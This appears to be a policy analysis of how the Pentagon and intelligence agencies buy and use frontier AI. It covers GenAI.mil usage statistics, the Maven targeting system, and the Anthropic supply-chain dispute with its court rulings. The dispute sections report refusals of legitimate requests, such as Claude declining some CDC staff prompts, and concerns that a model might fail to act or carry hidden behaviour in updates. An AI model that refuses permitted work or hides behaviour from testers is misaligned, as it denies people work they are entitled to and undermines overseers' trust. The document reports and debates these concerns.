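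| Vague requirements | Maven's early contracts gave officials no way to hold suppliers to weekly deliveries |
| Testing | Commerce Department officials said universal AI tests do not yet exist |
| Pricing | The Army rejected a licence costing about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million for the fleet |

Only some of these problems slow access, and others came from hurrying. To get Maven's technology as quickly as possible, the Pentagon funded it without well-defined requirements, and officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs Maven, had to add them to later contracts. FEMA used an existing contract for a tool that drafts disaster plans because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. As a result, it couldn't make the supplier test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool.

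Price also gives agencies a reason not to install every new version. GSA staff test leading models repeatedly to find out whether a newer one justifies its often much higher price. Checking this before an upgrade is sensible, but the 30-day target leaves little time for it.

Contracting probably does not explain the delays on GenAI.mil, though. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using "other transaction" agreements, which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing rules. Grok and ChatGPT reached the portal 13 months later. An ordinary purchase might have taken two years to reach a signature, so the flexible agreements saved time, but most of the wait came after the signing.

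GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require staff to record what they learned from buying AI, including contract wording that worked, and share it through a GSA website. All four agreed. An example from Veterans Affairs shows why this might help. The department retired a tool for detecting suicidal language in veterans' survey answers because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. Staff wrote down no lessons, even though the department had other AI projects for suicide prevention. Shared lessons could save the next buyer some of the months spent on drafting, but they won't get a model through security review.

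### Orders without instructions

Courtney says Pentagon leaders demand wartime speed from buyers who still work at a peacetime pace, without telling those buyers how to change. GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon lacked department-wide guidance on buying AI, and he says Hegseth's strategy and the 2026 defence act set deadlines without providing it. He considers the Air Force's guide for AI buyers the best, but it is an informal handbook that program offices follow inconsistently.

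The January strategy makes speed a primary criterion but does not specify how contracting officers should score it, what proof they should ask of a supplier, or what happens if the supplier promises 30 days and takes 60. Without such instructions, a careful officer will probably fall back on the old process because nobody gets into trouble for following it. Courtney wants a binding instruction within 90 days, a standard clause letting every part of the department use a model that one part has bought, and joint training for AI buyers. He does not estimate the cost and expects the services to resist giving up control of their own testing.

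In section 4(a) of NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to revise their procurement processes by 3 October 2026. The order covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, but it requires access "without delay", which is harder to check than a 30-day deadline.

The deadline fell a month after ChatGPT and Grok had reached GenAI.mil, so the new processes neither lengthened nor shortened the delays in the table. Standard contract wording is probably the most useful thing they could provide. Officials at every agency GAO examined said that vetted terms would help, and many had been writing their own. Templates would save the most time on small purchases and on extending a model from one agency to another. They would save less for a frontier model on a secret network, where most of the time goes to work by DISA, the NSA and the approving official.

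### Where the evidence on intelligence agencies runs out

Some intelligence agencies, including the NSA and NGA, are part of the Pentagon, so their staff should be able to use GenAI.mil for unclassified work. But they do their main work on top-secret networks, and the CIA is outside the Pentagon. No public table like the one above is possible for any of these agencies.

The few known dates are old. In May 2024, nearly 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put the model on an isolated cloud for U.S. intelligence agencies, which still had to test and approve it. The agencies may have become much faster since then. The NSA's access to Anthropic's Mythos suggests that at least one of them can get a model the public cannot buy, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary analyst has on a classified desktop.

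GAO's study does not show how long new models take to reach military and intelligence users. Its one intelligence-agency case was Maven at the NGA, which began years before the current generation of chatbots. The auditors could start from published inventories of AI projects for civilian agencies, but for the Pentagon they had to pick cases with officials' help from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

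Classified cloud hosting already seems to be available. When Oracle joined the May agreements, it said it already ran secret and top-secret cloud regions for the U.S. government (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Other providers have them too. But a cloud region that can host a model may not have one installed, or enough chips to serve thousands of analysts. Outsiders cannot tell whether a CIA analyst is using last month's model or one from 2024.

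## Whether access turns into use

The Pentagon publishes far more about how many people have opened GenAI.mil than about what they do with it. By July 2026 almost 1.7 million people had used the portal, out of a workforce of about three million. In September an official estimated that half a million of them used AI nearly every day. Officials have claimed large time savings on particular tasks without showing how they measured them. The strongest public evidence that AI has changed military operations comes from the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform that is older than the portal and relies only partly on frontier models.

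### How many people use GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil gained users fastest at the start. In February 2026, two months after launch, the War Department claimed more than one million unique users (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, put the total at 1.2 million in April (DefenseScoop, 2026), and the CDAO put it at 1.6 million in June. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported the July figure of almost 1.7 million. On 22 September, three weeks after ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, was still using 1.7 million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Either the new models attracted few people who had not already tried Gemini, or Mazol was repeating an old number.

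These are running totals, which can only rise. A sergeant who tried the portal once in December and never came back still counts as a user. A count of active users would include only people who used the portal in a given day, week or month. Officials and journalists often use "adoption" loosely to mean the share of staff who count as users, but an office has adopted AI in the sense that matters for absorption only if its work has changed.

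Reported workforce figures also vary. Fortune (2026) compared the 1.7 million users with a workforce of three million military and civilian staff, while Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, used 3.5 million in June.

| Measure | People | Share of 3 million | Share of 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used GenAI.mil at least once (July to September 2026) | 1.7 million | 57% | 49% |
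| Use AI "pretty much every day" (Mazol, September) | About 500,000 | 17% | 14% |
| Use AI "every day" (Michael, June) | 1.5 million | 50% | 43% |
| Used GenAI.mil in one week (September) | More than 2 million | 67% | 57% |
| Had signed up for training (Michael, June) | 50,000 | 1.7% | 1.4% |

A reporter can therefore use the same count of users to write that most of the Pentagon uses AI or that less than half does. The true share may be lower than either claim suggests, because contractors also use the portal and the workforce figure may not include them.

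Michael put the number of daily GenAI.mil users at 1.5 million, and Mazol later put it at half a million. Both can be right only if two-thirds of the daily users stopped over the summer. Michael's figure, reported in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), matches the running total at the time, so he was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in. Mazol's estimate is more careful, though he hedged it ("seem to be using").

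The weekly figure is the hardest to explain. Graham (2026) attributed it to a top Pentagon official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, published two days after Mazol spoke. If the official and Mazol were counting the same thing, more people used the portal in that week than Mazol said had used it since it opened. The official may have counted visits rather than people, or Mazol's total may have been out of date by then.

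The number of prompts suggests light use, at least in the spring. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May, citing a post from Michael's office. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or about two a week. Even if only half a million people had sent all the prompts, each would have averaged about one per working day. Heavy use may have grown since, but officials haven't published a later count of prompts.

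### The 1,775% claim

Michael's best-known figure is a 1,775% rise in the Pentagon's AI use, from 80,000 people to 1.5 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the date of the starting figure is less clear. According to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026), Michael said in May that the increase had taken a year. In June he dated the 80,000 to December 2025, when the portal opened. Mazol dates it to January 2025, the start of Trump's second term, when staff used what he calls "homebrew, bespoke models" built inside the department.

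The difference affects how much of the growth can be credited to the portal. According to Michael's June account, GenAI.mil added 1.4 million users in six months, but according to Mazol's, some of that growth may have come before the portal existed. The percentage increase also depends heavily on the starting number when that number is small. If 160,000 people had been using AI at the start, the rise to the same 1.5 million would have been 838%.

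*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives that percentage beside an adoption rate of roughly 43%. The two figures are consistent, since almost any large organization starting near zero could report both. Rogelberg doubts whether the work is any good. She notes that in the private economy, analysts have found that AI saves some workers up to an hour a day but has little or no effect on overall productivity, because too few people use it.

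### Counting projects instead of people

The usual measure for the rest of the federal government is the number of AI projects. In TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*, a Brookings Institution fellow summarizes his own study of these projects. Agencies reported about 700 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, while the number of agencies reporting rose from 21 to 41. Some of the growth comes from clearer instructions and changes in how agencies report, though he thinks these do not explain all of it.

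This count covers very little of the national security enterprise. The White House budget office, which collects the inventories, does not require the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies to list their uses individually, and it excludes AI on national security systems at every agency. The inventories include unclassified projects at departments with a security role, such as Homeland Security and Justice. The fivefold rise is therefore evidence about civilian government. The Pentagon's 378 reported projects come from a separate list.

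The number of projects would be a poor measure of how much the Pentagon uses frontier models, because GenAI.mil could appear as one project whether it had a thousand users or a million. Brookings' findings on how reported uses are distributed across agencies may be more relevant. Five large agencies have accounted for more than half of all reported uses since 2023, and in 2025 the average large agency reported 211 uses while the average small one reported five. Small intelligence agencies may face the same shortage of money and specialists, but they publish nothing that would show it.

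### Claims of time saved

Most work on the portal is office work. Michael said in June that at this level "we're not talking about the warfighters in Central Command" but about the average employee. Some staff praised the portal in its early months for writing memos, slides and award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Others doubted it would become a "military force multiplier".

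Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, made the most specific claims about savings at a conference on 6 November 2026, which MeriTalk covered. His team built an agent with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division, and another for the White House's World Cup task force, to write short incident reports. Michael and the CDAO have made broader claims.

| Task | Time before | Time with AI | Who states it |
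|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber workflow, 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours | Hetrick, whose team built the agent |
| An incident report, World Cup task force | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Hetrick, whose team built the agent |
| An annual report to Congress | 200 hours | 5 hours | Michael, who did not name the report |
| "Many tasks" on GenAI.mil | Months | Days | CDAO, which runs the portal |

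Everyone in the last column built, runs or promotes the tool in question, and none of them has published a method. "100 hours" could mean 100 hours of labour, or a job that took four days, including three waiting in someone's inbox. An agent might shorten either, but only a cut in labour would free anyone to do other work.

The savings may still be real. The incident report is an especially plausible case, because language models are good at filling in standard forms from a few facts. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar jobs to staff with and without the agent, count the time people spent checking and correcting its work, and have someone who did not know which reports involved AI mark them for errors. Errors can easily cancel the gain. Saving 18.5 minutes on each of 20 reports frees about six hours, so if a coordination centre needs longer than that to fix a mistake in one of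 them, the agent has used up more time than it saved.

The comparison would also have to include the time spent building the agent. If five people worked on the cyber agent for two weeks, they would have spent 400 hours on it. At 85 hours saved per use, the total time saved would exceed that on the fifth use. The Army would get there quickly if its cyber teams all ran the same workflow, but it would take years if one team ran it once a year.

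Michael's example about Congress looks less impressive at the scale of the department. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, according to GAO data that Rogelberg cites. Using AI to cut each one from 200 hours to five would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time staff in an organization of three million. Glassman has said that a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years, but he did not name that report either.

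Hetrick's account is better evidence for how gains happen than for how large they are. Soldiers in the 101st already had access to GenAI.mil, but the agent came about only when his team sat with the cyber officers in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, learned their job and recruited them to spread the tool. That fits Berntsen's argument that access to a model is not enough. Hetrick's team also builds on platforms the department already runs, which probably saves a lot of time. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, says a new system can take 18 months to go from first solicitation to authority to operate, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

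### What the Maven Smart System does

Palantir built most of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video programme that began in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, gives the fullest public description.

The platform gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data onto one map. U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box, and a person checks whether the label is right. The user can then compare available aircraft or missiles in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel, order an attack, and watch the result. Stanley said in March that staff used to do this on eight or nine separate systems, "literally moving detections left and right" between them.

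Large language models came later, with Claude supplied through Palantir on classified networks. Analysts can question the system in ordinary language, ask for possible courses of action, or have it look for patterns in thousands of detections. Another tool helps officials determine which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Nobody has published the measurements behind either figure.

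If the official is roughly right, most of the improvement came from older, narrower AI and years of joining up data. Maven would then be stronger evidence for the value of absorbing technology than of getting fast access to new models, although a fivefold gain from language models would still be substantial.

Maven has far fewer users than GenAI.mil, but they use it for work closer to combat. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and by September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000, about 3% of the workforce, Harper reported. Some 5,500 Marines used it in the month before a training summit in August (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Marine Corps replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. Account counts don't capture that kind of change. A licence signed on 1 October opened the platform to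 every Marine command.

Training has lagged behind delivery of the Maven system. Mike Clowser, who leads the Maven training plan at the Army's centre for command training, said units were getting the system so fast that instruction had to catch up (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). His colleagues were developing a standard eight-hour course for operators.

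### Whether Maven changed outcomes

The most quoted measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this compares an exercise with a war, and communications, sensors and weapons also improved in the 20 years between them. The count of 20 probably leaves out people elsewhere who collected the data and maintained the software.

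The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a harder test. U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't show how it reached that figure. Officials told reporters that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and that the system processes about six million pages of text a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands U.S. forces in the region, said AI tools had cut the time for some work from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

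Roughly half of the targets in the first four days therefore came on the first day, when commanders were presumably working through lists they had drawn up before the war. Maven may have helped less in finding those targets than in deciding what should hit each one and when. In June, Michael said that people develop the target lists "independent of AI" and that AI helps with timing, weather and the position of friendly forces. But Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Both accounts could be true if analysts put the list together and Maven ranked it, but the officials have not explained it that way.

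More strikes per day are a military gain only if they help to win. The war also exposed a shortage of munitions that faster targeting makes worse, because a force that can pick targets ten times as fast will run through its missiles sooner unless factories keep up. Stanley said the war showed that the department needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. Maven's managers are now adding data on supply, readiness and budgets, which may eventually matter as much as the speed of the strikes.

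### A strike on old data

On the first day of the war, U.S. forces hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them students. In March, the New York Times reported that a U.S. military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

The people who spoke to reporters blamed human decisions, not AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* traced the error to old information that people had compiled. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt it was military. Three sources later told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old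 intelligence. The warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These accounts rest on anonymous sources and a preliminary finding.

If the accounts are accurate, neither a newer model nor faster software would have prevented the strike by itself. A system that automatically compared old and new images might have detected the walls, but the software already had a warning and people overrode it. The case also shows how speed can make careful review harder. A commentator for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that in the Iran campaign the time for human deliberation had shrunk almost to nothing. When a process takes seconds, a reviewer who wants an hour to check a building's history has to hold everyone else up.

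### Data that AI cannot reach

Data is also the main obstacle away from the battlefield. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, examined two military processes that could gain as much from AI as targeting has. These are ammunition resupply for Army artillery and missile units, and a joint command's planning cycle for daily air missions, which still takes 72 hours. CSET concluded that the software would be easier than the data. Much of the data exists only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that each unit formats differently.

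The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces with fuel, food and spare parts, has the same problem on a larger scale. It handles roughly 13 billion transactions a year and supports supply chains worth $55 billion to $60 billion. Adarryl Roberts, its chief information officer, said on 20 October 2026 that the agency was working towards a single authoritative source of data so that staff would not have to go "to various systems" (MeriTalk, 2026). He added that connecting the systems is not enough, because inconsistent practices in parts of the agency make data hard to share.

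If one depot records a pump as "in stock" when it arrives and another does so only after inspection, a model that reads both databases will add the numbers together and get a wrong total. No one can see the error from the answer alone. Such errors can have effects for years because some weapon parts take two to five years to buy and deliver. An agency that predicts demand badly in 2026 may be short of the part in 2030.

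Hegseth's January order on sharing data was meant to remove the bureaucratic part of this problem, and CSET thinks leadership support has never been stronger. The CDAO's department-wide data work covers 800 sources, according to MeriTalk. An order can make an office share its data, but someone still has to find out what each column means.

### Too few people, and too little computing

That job falls to technical staff, and the Pentagon does not know how many it has. An older GAO review, summarized by FEDweek, found that the department had not assigned anyone to define its AI workforce or mark AI jobs in its personnel systems, and could not say which posts needed AI skills. Across the federal government, fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical job notices since 2016 explicitly asked for AI skills, according to the Brookings study. The share rose to about 8% by 2024, after a hiring push under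 Biden, but the author thinks cuts early in Trump's second term may have interrupted the increase.

The Pentagon said in February 2025 that it would cut its civilian workforce by 5% to 8%, and it reportedly lost about 10% over the year. The 10% figure does not show how many were engineers or data specialists. Losing other staff can also set an AI project back, for example a clerk who knew why a database has two columns for the same date.

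AI could in principle make up for some of the staff losses. If 10% of staff leave and the work stays the same, each person who remains has to do about 11% more, or about four and a half extra hours in a 40-hour week. Someone who saves an hour a day with AI would cover that. But if only the 17% of staff who use AI nearly every day save that hour, the average saving across the department is about 50 minutes a week per person, less than a fifth of the time needed. The share of near-daily users may be higher among civilians, who do more office work than soldiers, and some of the lost work may not have needed doing.

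In an August 2025 Council on Foreign Relations article on the Pentagon's "scaling trap", Radha Plumb, who led the CDAO under Biden, and Michael Horowitz warned of a department with too few people to work in the old way and without the tools to work in a new one. The Pentagon has since gained the tools through GenAI.mil, at least for unclassified work.

Heavier use also needs more computing. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into every product "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and he wants staff to use smaller models where they are good enough. This is sensible, since a memo does not need the most expensive model on the portal, but the department could have to ration AI if it succeeds in getting more people to use it.

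### Moving the CDAO under the research office

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO into the research and engineering office. The CDAO had previously ranked equally with that office and the chief information officer. Officials said the change was the next step towards "a uniform, AI-first push" and would add no layers of review. The argument for the move is that one senior official, Michael, can now choose the models, pay for the engineering and push the services to use the result, whereas the CDAO previously had to negotiate with an office of equal rank.

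Plumb and Horowitz thought it would do the opposite. They feared that putting AI under research would lead the services to see it as still an experiment, and that the CDAO's projects would have to go through the ordinary budget process. Their main evidence was the Pentagon's effort to link its sensors, commanders and weapons in one network, of which Maven is now a central part. They wrote that under the old arrangement, that effort had a basic working version in 18 months and had spread worldwide six months later. But Plumb was defending an office she used to run, and in April 2025, as CSIS notes, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and was not tracking progress towards specific goals.

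Events since then have mostly contradicted the prediction of a slowdown. GenAI.mil opened less than four months after the move. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Maven Smart System to become a program of record, a formal program with its own place in the budget, and put the CDAO in charge of it. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system, more than it would usually request for a research experiment.

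None of this proves that the move helped, because Hegseth and Michael wanted a rapid rollout and might have got one under either arrangement. The critics also worried about getting tools from trials into wide use, and there is less evidence on that. When Pentagon leaders appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury to run the Maven Smart System from inside the CDAO, sources told DefenseScoop (2026) that the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence that the system was moving beyond "fragmented deployments" in its combatant commands.

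## The Anthropic dispute and who sets the terms of use

Claude never reached the GenAI.mil portal because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic had already cleared most of the hurdles that held up its competitors. It had a top-secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and was the first frontier lab with models on classified networks. In June 2025 the Pentagon also authorized Claude for sensitive unclassified data at IL5. Faster approvals cannot close a gap caused by this kind of disagreement.

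### How the talks failed

Most of the agreed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. From March 2025, Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its usage policy was looser than the public policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited the two disputed uses.

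In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could join GenAI.mil only if the company dropped every restriction and accepted "all lawful uses". Officials say Anthropic had presented 25 pages of restrictions, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March.

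Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

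Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The war with Iran began the following day.

Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by 1 September. The two sides never signed the contract, and the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May agreements on classified networks.

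### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no say over a chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute said in an institute statement on Lin's ruling that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

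A veto would be most dangerous in wartime. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to either limit. No commander could accept that during an attack. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible by allowing exceptions, but the offer would also have made a company executive part of the decision. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role.

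The Pentagon also worried about how the model would behave. A contract limits what users do only if they obey it, but a company can train a model to refuse. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, but an officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand what the software will refuse to do.

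The government threatened to commandeer Claude as essential and then called its maker a threat, which Lin thought was contradictory. The two positions are easier to reconcile than she suggests, because a supplier that the military cannot replace or control is riskier than one it can stop using immediately. Michael told the Times in May that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely so heavily on one company. The risk of relying on one company is a good argument for having several suppliers, but it does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for tasks like payroll.

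### Anthropic's case

In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its own product's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

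Taken this way, the comparison with Raytheon partly helps Anthropic's case. A missile maker tells its customer the range and conditions in which the missile works, and sensible officers stay within those limits. A general-purpose model has no such fixed limits, and its maker may learn how it fails before anyone else does. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. If they disagreed with Anthropic about its reliability, they could have run realistic trials like those the directive on autonomous weapons already requires. The company's knowledge gives officials a strong reason to listen to its warnings, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision.

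The limit on surveillance rests more on a view of the law than on engineering. Anthropic argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully obtain people's location data, purchases and public posts, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Companies have no special authority to decide how the law should change, but a contract for "all lawful uses" lets the agency's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and courts seldom review secret programmes.

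The legal fight was about the government's punishment of Anthropic. Nobody disputed that the company could decline the contract or that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Lin's order covers internal discussions, public statements and the evidence on Anthropic's technical control, and it supports the company most clearly on technical control. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a Claude model or shut it down once the model is running on a government system. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of what the company had said in public.

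### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The laws define such a risk differently, which partly explains why the judges disagreed.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
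| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have been able to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

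National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second case was decided on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied hostile intent because it appeared alongside "sabotage" and "malicious". Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao disagreed. They held that a company that trains a model not to do certain tasks has manipulated it, whatever its motive. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

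Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress passed the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk the label of a national security threat.

Her worry about breadth is well founded. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, so a defence secretary could make a similar case against any of them. The law provides some restraint by requiring the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the judges accepted a finding that Lin, looking at much the same events under the other law, thought had almost no support.

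The majority also relied on a weaker factual claim than the Pentagon's original one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after installation. The court found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Updates do carry a real risk, since a company could hide an unwanted behaviour in a new version and testers might miss it, but a hostile employee at any other lab could do the same.

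On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. AFPI urged the judges to refuse. On 18 November the Trump administration did the same, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

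Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. Even if the court rehears the case, the designation will probably stay in force until it rules. In April the panel refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

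Until then, defence contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but they may use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies may buy it.

### The two clauses in NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 three months after the designation, and two of its clauses turn the Pentagon's position into general policy. According to Crowell & Moring, one requires agencies to use contract terms to ensure that no supplier or adversary can "prevent use of" an AI system, disable it, degrade it or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

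The clause covers what a supplier is able to do, so a company's good intentions don't satisfy it. It changes little on a classified network, where the government controls each update, but it would matter more on a cloud service where the company can replace a model overnight. An agency using such a service would have to approve each significant update, which could lengthen the wait for new models, even though the same memorandum directs agencies to shorten it. It is less clear whether refusals the company trained into the model before delivery would count as "preventing use", but an agency that tested and accepted the model would have weak grounds for complaint.

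The other clause tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agencies may end a contract "for convenience", which assigns no blame and normally means paying for work already done, or "for default", which treats the supplier as having broken the contract and can damage its future bids. Crowell & Moring thinks the clause is aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

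The word "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal would not be enough, though officials will decide what makes a pattern. The memorandum also allows waivers of up to a year, so an agency could keep a supplier it needs while it looks for a replacement. A year is long enough to install another model, but probably too short for a small agency to rebuild years of work around the new model. The memorandum also bars unlawful surveillance, so a company could cite it when refusing to help with such surveillance, but not when refusing to help with lawful surveillance.

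### What the ban cost

In the first days of March, the State and Treasury departments dropped Claude, and Homeland Security moved to block its staff from Anthropic's tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic on testing models for dangerous nuclear information, sent the company stop-work orders. Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended the orders behind these decisions but did not require anyone to start using Claude again.

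In mid-July, the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software used for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or put their Pentagon business at risk. About a month later, it told them to "stand by" because they were "not required to remove" the products for now. It also warned that the outcome of the litigation could change the guidance again. A Pentagon official said the reprieve was temporary and the order to purge Anthropic was absolute.

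A company that started removing Claude in July may have wasted money, while one that waited risked losing its contracts. The scope of the work is also hard to define, because a firm may have written code with Claude's help or bought a tool from a subcontractor that calls Claude in the background. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance". Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because it does not depend on a single model. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling made the threat of removal more serious.

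Pentagon officials say the replacement went smoothly. They told the Times that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude Gov now ran other frontier models, and that the Maven system no longer used Anthropic's tools. One official, speaking anonymously, said the military had kept immediate access to the most advanced AI throughout and had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That would be much faster than the eight weeks a Google executive gave for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the spring, but the Times didn't name the version or the network.

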